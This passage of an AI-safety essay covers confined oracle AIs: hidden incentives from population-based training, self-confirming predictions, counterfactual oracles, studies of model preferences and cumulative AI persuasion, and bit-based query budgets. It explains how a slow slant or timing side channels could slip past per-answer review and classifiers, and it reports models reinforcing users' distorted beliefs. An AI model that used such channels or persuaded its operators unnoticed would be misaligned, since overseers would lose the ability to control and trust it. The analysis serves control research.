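Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this change, large populations often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from its current reward, but the replacement step ranked programs by their reward in the last round of the interval. In that round a steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector loses 1/2, so the step kept copying the cooperators.

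The incentive sometimes affected behavior without this extra step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, learned to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore all future rewards. Because the program usually repeated its last action, most of its cooperation came right after earlier cooperation, when rewards are higher, and this raised its estimate of the value of cooperating.

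Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. They assumed that showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and that readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Recommenders that went through population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but they also changed readers' interests more, and changed both those interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. Because the reader responses were assumed, the simulation cannot be used to estimate how much real news services change their readers, but it does show that a different training method can increase the change without any change in how success is measured.

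The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program from one copy of the environment to another so that the program cannot benefit from its earlier actions. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the ordinary level, although the rate still reached 20% with ten programs and very short intervals. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

A developer of a confined AI could bring back a hidden incentive just by choosing between versions of it. Suppose she tests twenty versions, each trained on an episodic reward, and keeps the one whose customers come back most often. Like the replacement step, her choice favours whichever version has the most useful influence on customers over many answers, although no version's reward counted more than one answer.

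### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle with a perfectly episodic reward can still have a reason to influence people, because giving an answer may affect whether it proves correct. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-aware if it considers the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and consequence-blind if it does not. A short-sighted oracle may be consequence-aware, although every consequence-blind oracle is short-sighted.

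The difference appears in self-confirming predictions, which come true because people hear them, like the forecast of a rising share price. If a highly trusted oracle predicts a fall instead, investors sell and the price falls. Either prediction would be correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle should give.

Rubi and Johannes give an example in which announcing an 80% chance of some event would make the chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. If the oracle loses reward in proportion to its squared error, its expected loss is p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The expected loss is 0.16 for announcing 80% and 0.21 for announcing 30%, so an oracle that maximises its expected reward announces 80%. An oracle that just reports its estimate has no preference between them. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the second kind of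 oracle, since it earns the same reward in training with less calculation.

Over thousands of questions like this, the reward-maximising oracle would choose the more predictable outcome every time. Its answers would share a slant, even though it handles each question separately and has no goal beyond the current question. A rule that picks the same kind of answer each time is enough to produce that slant.

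Rubi and Johannes worry about the extreme case of a slant towards predictability, since the most predictable world may be one in which everybody is dead. But they also point out a limit, which is that people will not usually act on a prediction if they can see that doing so would hurt them. Predictions that work through people's reactions will therefore tend to look good to the people who hear them. The falling share price is an exception, because selling makes sense for each investor even though all of them lose.

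### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the operator wants to know F, a company's profit next quarter. The procedure is as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, o.
2. With some small probability, such as 1 in 100, an erasure event E happens.
3. If E does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
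4. If E does happen, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits until F is known, and pays a reward according to how close o was.

Let I be 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². Since only erased answers earn anything, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected profit given that nobody reads the prediction. The oracle cannot affect that figure, because in those cases its answer reaches nobody.

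A counterfactual oracle would gain nothing by crafting an answer to win its release, because its reward is fixed at 0 if people read the answer, and an unread answer can't persuade anyone. A commenter on *Oracle paper* proposed that the oracle could give such an answer to every question and wait until somebody read it. Armstrong replied that an oracle with episodic reward has no incentive to influence what happens after its episode ends. The design therefore relies on episodic reward, as the low-bandwidth oracle does.

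Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, the counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but the operator must be able to find out the correct answer when the oracle's answer is erased. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even when nobody has seen the oracle's answer. The operator also must not put the question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might predict that she will, and its answer would then describe a world in which people have seen the second oracle's answer.

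Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on their 26 fictional companies, whose profits change when investors read a prediction. Company i earns 26 − i if investors read no prediction about it. A small neural network learned to predict profits from erased episodes only. Its error on those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because it kept predicting what each company would earn without a published prediction.

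The counterfactual oracle therefore has no incentive to influence anyone, but its answers still influence people. In this simulation, publishing its predictions raises every positive profit by 30%. The design helps a lot against deliberate manipulation, but an operator worried about cumulative influence still has to examine the effects of the published answers.

### Drift without a goal

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained their network only on erased episodes. Their formula for a company's profit, 70% of the profit in silence plus 60% of the prediction, also shows what would happen if a developer trained it on published outcomes instead, and retrained it after each round. Let v be the profit in silence and pₜ the prediction in round t. The network learns to predict whatever happened last time, so

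pₜ₊₁ = 0.7v + 0.6pₜ.

For company 20, v is 6. The first prediction is 6 and the company earns 7.8. The next prediction is 7.8 and it earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. After that come 9.53 and 9.92, and the sequence settles at

p = 4.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 10.5.

Each round of retraining closes 40% of the remaining gap, so after ten rounds the prediction is already 10.47. The company earns 75% more than it would have if the network had made no prediction, and the same is true of every other company that earns anything. The network only repeats the latest result, and it has no goal, no memory of a plan and no incentive to raise profits.

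An operator who compares the system's final predictions with the results will find nothing wrong, because the system predicts 10.5 and the company earns 10.5. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a model shaping data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight. To detect the change, the operator would need to know what the company would have earned if nobody had published a prediction, which the counterfactual oracle's erased episodes show.

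In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives back the same model, as happens at 10.5. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty for errors is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge. In the company example, the response is 0.6. If it were 1.1, predictions would go from 6 to 10.8 to 16.08 and keep growing.

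One of their examples, a biased coin, shows how this drift differs from the effect of an incentive. In a simplified version, a forecaster announces that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θ, and the actual chance is then 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. If μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and the forecaster announces even odds (θ = 0), the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

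A consequence-blind forecaster who keeps updating on past results ends at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125, where it announces a 62.5% chance of heads and the actual chance is the same. A consequence-aware forecaster who minimises expected squared error chooses θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. It announces 66.7%, but the actual chance is 63.3%. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also pushes the coin further from even odds and so makes it easier to predict, and the expected squared error falls from 0.2344 to 0.2333. With these numbers, simple retraining moves the coin's chance of heads by 2.5 percentage points, and awareness of consequences adds less than one percentage point.

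In both of these examples, retraining leads to a single stable prediction, so a biased starting point makes no difference in the long run. The starting point matters when several predictions can confirm themselves. Suppose an oracle names the company that will earn the most and publishes a self-confirming forecast for that company alone. The forecast raises the company's profit to 1.75 times what it would have been, while the others earn their original amounts, at most 25. A company that would have earned 15 then earns 26.25 and comes first. So each of the eleven companies that would have earned 15 or more becomes the correct answer once the oracle names it. An oracle that favours names that were common in its training data could choose one of the eleven every time and never be wrong.

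Separate counterfactual oracles can also drift toward self-confirming predictions. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. Under the company formula, an oracle that expects the other to publish q predicts 4.2 + 0.6q. The two predictions agree only when both are 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was supposed to avoid. A single oracle has a similar problem if its operators keep rephrasing questions whose answers were erased, because the training signal then comes from a world where people have read the oracle's answers.

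### Preferences in present language models

Researchers can test whether real models lean the same way in unrelated conversations. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known evidence that they do. Mazeika's team asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a single number, its utility, that would predict the choices. The utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and larger models less often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The team concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

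A consistent ranking of outcomes shows that a model can favor the same ones across conversations without remembering earlier conversations, since the same trained network produces every answer. The ranking does not show that the model is trying to bring any outcome about. A model could also have an aim that it does not reveal when asked to choose between outcomes, and finding one would take tests designed to uncover hidden objectives.

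Later work suggests that the preferences depend heavily on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They either asked the bare question or made the choice part of a task, such as writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video blog script. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

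In the same study, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the task significantly shifted the models' choices in 37% of 300 comparisons between tasks. Relative to its own average, every model favoured richer "Global North" countries more when it answered the bare question, and "Global South" countries more when it wrote a video script.

These results are evidence against a single fixed set of values governing everything a model writes, but not against a consistent slant within one kind of writing. If a million people ask the same model for news articles, its choices may lean the same way in all of them, even if they would lean differently in school essays. Operators who test a model only with bare questions could misjudge the size and direction of its slant.

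Two studies found other kinds of inconsistency. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) found that a model favored physical attractiveness when the person making a dating decision was a man, and financial success when the person was a woman. This too could produce a steady slant, in one direction for men and another for women. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models express in short and long answers. The two agreed very weakly in models that had received no tuning after their initial training, and models in general were less consistent about contentious public issues than about everyday moral dilemmas. The lower consistency on contentious issues gives some reassurance about politics, because inconsistent leanings partly cancel.

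If a model's preferences work like goals, the model should put more effort into tasks that serve them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. They told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

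A panel of other language models compared the results without seeing what the prompt had promised. Excluding ties, it chose the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The tested models could write better when prompted, as work that followed a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence that a model will act to fulfil them elsewhere.

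This is good evidence against the idea that these models work harder for whatever they rank highly. But the test measured quality, and a slanted answer can be as good as an even-handed one. Zhou and Ackerman mention a result more relevant to slant. Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' advice about charitable donations followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model might therefore recommend the same kind of charity in thousands of separate conversations without trying to help that charity.

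## What studies show about repeated small influences on people

The fourth premise of the argument is that the effects of answers last and combine. Whether it holds depends on how quickly people forget and drift back towards their earlier views.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each answer shifts a reader's belief by e, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next answer. If xₙ is the total after n answers, then

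xₙ = r·xₙ₋₁ + e = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at e/(1 − r). If e is 0.1 points on a 100-point scale of agreement and r is 0.9, the ceiling is 1 point, and the reader reaches 90% of it after 22 answers. If r is 0.99, the ceiling is 10 points, and reaching 90% of it takes about 230 answers. After that, further slanted answers mostly keep the belief where it is. Without fading, 10,000 answers would add up to 1,000 points, ten times the length of the scale.

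An experiment that measures beliefs once, right after one exposure, can estimate e but not r. A follow-up weeks later can estimate how much of the shift remains. To find out whether a second shift adds to the first, researchers have to expose the same people repeatedly and measure their beliefs along the way, and few have done so.

### Single conversations

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure the effect of one conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade the participant of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 percentage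 points relative to a control group, and Grok-3 shifted it by 9.1.

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect. If 40% remains after a month, the effect of having one such conversation every month can build up to at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 97% of it remains after each day, so the ceiling is about 33 times the effect of one exposure for someone exposed daily, and about 330 times for someone exposed ten times a day. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how often people consult the system. These multiples make sense only for small shifts, since nobody can move 33 times 12 points on a 100-point scale, and small shifts may not fade at the same rate as large ones.

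A second set of experiments followed people for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and had prepared for them. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the experiments on political attitudes rated their views again. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

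The same paper includes an experiment on behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group. About four and a half months later they received another £1, and the researchers detected no effect on how much they gave.

These results suggest that influence fades quickly, but they count against a constant r. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% remaining, and even the low end of their margin of error was 3%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and the researchers had not registered a plan for the later follow-up. Still, a gap that large suggests people lose most of a shift early and the rest slowly.

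If e were 0.1 and 14% of each shift lasted indefinitely, a thousand answers would produce a lasting shift of 14 points, and the ceiling of e/(1 − r) would not apply to that part. Nobody has followed participants long enough to know whether that 14% is permanent.

A much smaller experiment found no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued for judging certain acts more leniently. In an analysis of 26 people, the average rating of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.49 to 7.10 right after the conversation, and was 6.97 when they rated the acts again up to two weeks later. An analysis of 47 people also found that the effect persisted. Two weeks is short, and with so few participants the result is weak evidence against the fading that the larger experiments found.

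All of these experiments measured the effect of a conversation and how long that effect lasted, not whether effects accumulate across conversations. Many participants in the 2026 experiments on attitudes came back for several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

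Some evidence suggests that effects combine within a single conversation. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. In 2026 the researchers made an AI write at the length and speed of a human debater. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. Across all the human and AI groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. This means each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, so the thirtieth claim would add much less than the third.

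Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that makes more claims may just be more likely to hit on the one that a particular listener finds convincing. If so, the effects of the claims may not be adding up at all. In their data, accurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as inaccurate ones, so a reviewer who checked each answer and removed every false claim might leave much of the influence in place.

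### Slant that people do not notice

The models in those experiments argued openly for a position. A slanted system would be less conspicuous, and experiments with writing assistants come closer to that. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that these participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

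Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 participants. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the position the assistant favoured. The news aggregator Particle.news, in its summary *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

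Most participants thought the suggestions reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. The researchers told people about the bias either before or after the task. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that the team was surprised when neither warning reduced the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Its explanation is that people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and that expressing a view can change what the writer believes.

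This is good evidence that a slant can influence people without their noticing. But these experiments measured attitudes after a single exposure. A writer sees many suggestions during one task, and the surveys cannot separate the effect of the first suggestion from that of the twentieth. They also don't show what participants thought a month later.

Some of an AI's influence can outlast its assistance, at least briefly. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified tissue images for a simulated medical diagnosis, helped by a fictitious AI system that made a particular kind of error. In one experiment, people kept making the system's errors after it was taken away. This suggests that a confined AI's effect on its operator's judgement continues after a session ends.

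### Three hundred answers in one session

The clearest measurement of accumulation comes from a task about judging faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but fifty people called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad, because using the small bias in the noisy data helped it predict people's answers.

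Another fifty people then did the task with the classifier. In each of 300 trials, a participant judged a set of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the participants' first answers. Before the interaction began, participants had called 49.9% of the sets sad. In their first answers, they called 50.7% sad during the first fifty trials with the classifier and 61.4% during the last fifty.

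The rise averages about 0.04 percentage points per trial, far too small for anyone to notice from one trial to the next. The participants answered before the classifier did, so they had learned to judge the faces more as it did, rather than just copying its answers.

They also stayed below the classifier's own rate of 65%. The limit on such influence may depend on the source as well as on forgetting, because someone who gradually adopts a source's judgement has no reason to go beyond it. Small shifts towards a moderate position would then stop there, however many answers followed.

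Glickman and Sharot ran the same procedure with other people's answers instead of the classifier's and found no growth in bias. Those answers were less biased to begin with, which explains part of the difference, but the label also mattered. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the bias grew only from 50.5% to 55.3%, and participants changed their answer in 17% of disagreements, compared with 33% when the answers were labelled as an AI's.

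In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that always overestimated made their own estimates too high, while working with an accurate algorithm made them more accurate. When fifty people worked only with the biased algorithm, their error grew by about one percentage point per block of trials. Participants who had worked with both algorithms thought the accurate one had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from the two.

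These experiments support the claim that small influences can combine, but the conditions favoured that result. Participants judged the same kind of thing hundreds of times in a row and had little reason to hold a firm opinion about it. Everything took place in one session, so the influence had little time to fade, and Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long the bias lasts. The slant also came from wrong answers, many of which a reviewer who knew the true average of each set could have caught. The argument about cumulative influence, by contrast, assumes that every answer passes its check.

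### Weeks of conversation

Randomised trials that last for weeks allow time for forgetting, but most measure feelings and habits. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They varied whether people used text or voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day. Those who spent more time were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, after adjusting for their starting scores.

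This does not establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell how much of the average change over the month came from holidays or the season. Finally, the chatbot was not trying to move anyone towards a particular belief.

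*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a later trial that did include a group without AI. Researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. People in the AI groups held twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks, and every week they reported whether they would rather take such problems to an AI or to a person. The main result was that the flattering AI made dealing with people feel harder and less rewarding over time. This is a cumulative effect on readers, but it concerns how they feel about other people, not any claim the AI made.

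Repeated use may also increase the influence of each later answer. In *Tailored to you* (2026), with each session participants found a chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. This happened in every group, whatever kind of chatbot it used, so repetition itself may be the cause. The pattern fits the earlier argument that trust built up by good answers makes e larger. But the study did not test whether participants who trusted the chatbot more also changed their beliefs more.

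Exposure can also become more frequent. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a working AI platform, where some users got a version with a more personal manner. They started 3.4% more sessions than other users in the first six days, 25.4% more in the next six, and 30.4% more in the last six. Over the same period, the extra time they spent fell from 9.3% to 2.6%. In the decay model, more frequent visits raise r because they leave less time for influence to fade. The experiment measured use of the service, not opinions.

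*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to measuring a dose. The researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user, ran 20 daily sessions on emotional or political topics, and estimated how much people's preferences changed per session. The impact depended on both the strength of the setting and the amount of exposure. However, the researchers did not vary which side the model took.

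To test directly whether influence accumulates, researchers need to record people's opinions at every stage of a repeated attempt to persuade them. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides such data for 770 participants, chosen to represent the adult population of Italy, who had four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI and reported after each session how far it had persuaded them. These data could show whether the fourth session adds to the effect of the first three or only restores what has faded. However, many users of AI assistants have far more than four sessions in a month.

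### Influence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked for harmful influence among ordinary users of Claude models. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, searching for those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. When checked against human ratings on a four-level scale, the classifier was within one level more than 95% of the time.

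The researchers found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They found signs that a distortion had taken hold in 0.048%, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that the model had endorsed. They think the second figure is probably a minimum, because misled users often do not realise it or do not come back to say so. The rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000.

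In many of these conversations, influence accumulated on a small scale. A user would mention a suspicion, the model would confirm it, and the user would build a larger suspicion on that answer. In most groups of conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, that potential grew as the conversations went on. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model were mostly stable.

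Sharma and colleagues argue that such episodes also compound over a person's life, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone across conversations.

The influence they found also had no common direction, because the model mostly confirmed what users already suspected, and different users suspected different things. One user became more certain that his colleagues were spying on him, and another that she was a prophet. This harm can be serious for each person, but like the Inflictors' shocks, the separate effects do not combine into a single large effect. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would probably miss a faint slant shared by a million conversations.

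Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms than to conversations in general. Approval ratings could therefore create a slant in the same way as returning customers in the earlier example of the developer who chooses between versions.

### Resistance and competing sources

People can learn to resist persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether a short warning makes people harder to persuade. Some participants read a general warning before talking with a model that tried to change their minds, and others did not. In one experiment, a third group also learned what that model was trying to achieve. The intervention helped, according to the paper's title.

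This seems to conflict with the failure of warnings in the autocomplete experiments, possibly because a person in an argument can recognise a persuasive move and answer it, while a person accepting a suggested end to a sentence has no opponent to resist. If so, warnings would help least against a slant spread over many ordinary answers. People do not always spot bad arguments in conversation either. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

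Other sources also oppose the AI's influence, and the decay model can include them in two ways. If a newspaper moves the reader by f in the opposite direction between one answer and the next, the ceiling becomes (e − f)/(1 − r). With e = 0.1, f = 0.08 and r = 0.99, it falls from 10 points to 2. If instead the reader's friends pull her back towards their own view, and pull harder the further she strays, the effect is like faster forgetting. A drop in r from 0.99 to 0.95 also lowers the ceiling to 2 points. Modest opposition can therefore cancel most of a slow drift. The reader has less of this protection when she has no second source, as may happen when she asks an oracle because nobody else can answer her questions.

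Outside the laboratory, e is probably smaller as well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes on one political issue, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that existing attitudes and limited attention have always restricted lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that differences in how many people see a message tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

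People may change their stated opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the later paper on expert persuaders reports that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information work well on opinions but less well on actions. A survey estimate of e is therefore a poor guide to how an operator will vote, spend or decide.

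### From these participants to a confined AI's readers

None of these studies involved a confined AI. Participants used ordinary models or simple programs built for the purpose, and most of the large effects came from models that were told to persuade and could write at length. An oracle that picks from a list of 32 approved replies cannot make 37 claims in a conversation. The experiment that slowed and shortened the AI's messages suggests that such limits would reduce an AI's influence, but the restricted AI still shifted opinion by nearly 10 points with messages of about 55 words.

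The face experiment is closer to a low-bandwidth oracle in one respect, because the classifier gave no reasons and could say only "more sad" or "more happy", which is one bit per answer. Three hundred bits were enough to shift how people judged new faces. But the procedure did not include telling participants the right answers, whereas the operator of the stock-picking oracle learns every week how its choice performed. She would see a run of bad picks in those results, but not a preference among equally good ones.

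No experiment described here tested the effect of thousands of coordinated answers on one belief. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by a thousand is not a substitute for such a test, because the calculation would require a value of r for small shifts, evidence that later answers add as much as earlier ones, and a system whose answers lean the same way. This lack of evidence does not show that confined systems are safe, because single-session experiments would miss a slow drift even if it were common.

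In a suitable experiment, two groups would use the same kind of source for several months. Both sources would give only acceptable answers, but one would consistently give those that favoured a particular view. The researchers would measure how strongly each group held that view at regular intervals to see whether the shifts accumulate. They would then remove the slant and keep measuring to see how quickly the shifts fade.

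The length of such an experiment matters even more than its size. Suppose opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. Researchers comparing the averages of the two groups would need about a million people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points after a single answer. If the shifts built up to 10 points, they would need about a hundred in each.

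## Query budgets

The simplest query budget caps the number of answers, for example at a thousand for the year. This cap is easy to enforce, but a "yes" uses as much of the budget as a ten-page report. An operator could instead cap the total information in the answers, measured in bits, or cap how far the answers depart from those of a source she already trusts.

### Counting bits

If a system picks each answer from a list L, then k answers carry at most

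k · log₂|L| bits.

A thousand yes/no answers carry at most 1,000 bits. That is 125 bytes, enough for a sentence or two of plain text.

The system can also convey information by declining to answer or by timing its replies. Allowing it to decline gives it three possible replies and raises the maximum for a thousand questions to 1,585 bits. If it can choose the second within a minute when each reply appears, the timing can add log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, per reply, nearly six times as much as the "yes" or "no" itself. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano prevents the system from using timing this way with a filter that accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten.

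To see what a cap on bits guarantees, compare the AI with a coin. Suppose the operator takes her yes/no answer from a coin flip and acts on it exactly as she would have acted on the AI's answer. Whatever the AI would have answered, the coin gives the same answer half the time. So if the AI can bring about some outcome for certain with one answer, the coin brings it about at least half the time. For k answers from a list L, the same reasoning gives

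P(outcome with the AI) ≤ |L|ᵏ · P(outcome with random answers).

One yes/no answer can at most double the probability of any outcome, and ten answers can multiply it by at most 1,024. This holds regardless of the AI's intelligence or goals, provided that it affects the world only through its answers.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. It loosens quickly as answers accumulate. With forty yes/no answers, the bound allows harm to be about 10¹² times as likely as it would be with random answers, and after a thousand it rules out almost nothing. The guarantee is also weak where random answers would often do harm. If a random one-bit answer would lead the operator into disaster one time in three, a bit chosen by the AI could raise the chance to two in three.

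The count also excludes what the question contributes. For example, "Should we adopt the plan in this 200-page report?" has a one-bit answer, but that bit may determine whether anyone carries out the whole plan.

### What happened to private databases

People who run confidential databases face a similar problem, and computer scientists have worked out much of the theory. Suppose a company's health service publishes totals but no individual records. A researcher asks how many employees have diabetes, and the answer is 38. She then asks how many employees other than Ana have it, and the answer is 37. Neither total identifies anybody, but the two together reveal that Ana has diabetes.

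Adding a random error to each total does little to protect against someone who can ask many questions, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003. Suppose a database holds one private bit for each of n people, and each answer is within E of the true count. The attacker asks for the count in every possible group of people, then looks for any database whose counts are all within E of the answers.

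Some people may have a bit that is 1 in the real database but 0 in the one she has found. The true count for this group is its full size, and her count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to people with the opposite error, so she is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, she recovers at least 960 bits.

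Nobody can ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that questions about randomly chosen groups are enough if the errors are small compared with √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 people. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than n. A health service that wants to answer many questions therefore has to make its answers much less accurate.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that follow-up questions reduce the number of questions a program can answer accurately. The program holds a sample of n records and has to give answers that are roughly right for the population the sample came from. If the questioner fixes all her questions in advance, plain averages from the sample stay accurate for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with n. If she can choose each question based on earlier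 answers, no efficient program can stay accurate for more than about n³ questions, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

In each round of their attack, the analyst asks roughly n² questions, designed so that accurate answers reveal one of the records in the sample. She then leaves that record out of her questions in later rounds. By the end she has recovered nearly the whole sample, and too few records remain to support accurate answers. For 1,000 records, n³ is a billion, though the theorem describes only how the limit grows, not its exact value.

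The best-known defence is differential privacy, which requires answers random enough that nobody can tell whether any one person's record is in the database. In the usual definition, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If this holds for each of k answers, one record can change the probability of the whole sequence by at most

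e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

The exponents add across answers, a property called composition. The owner of a database can therefore fix a total in advance, called the privacy budget, subtract each answer's exponent from it, and stop answering when it runs out.

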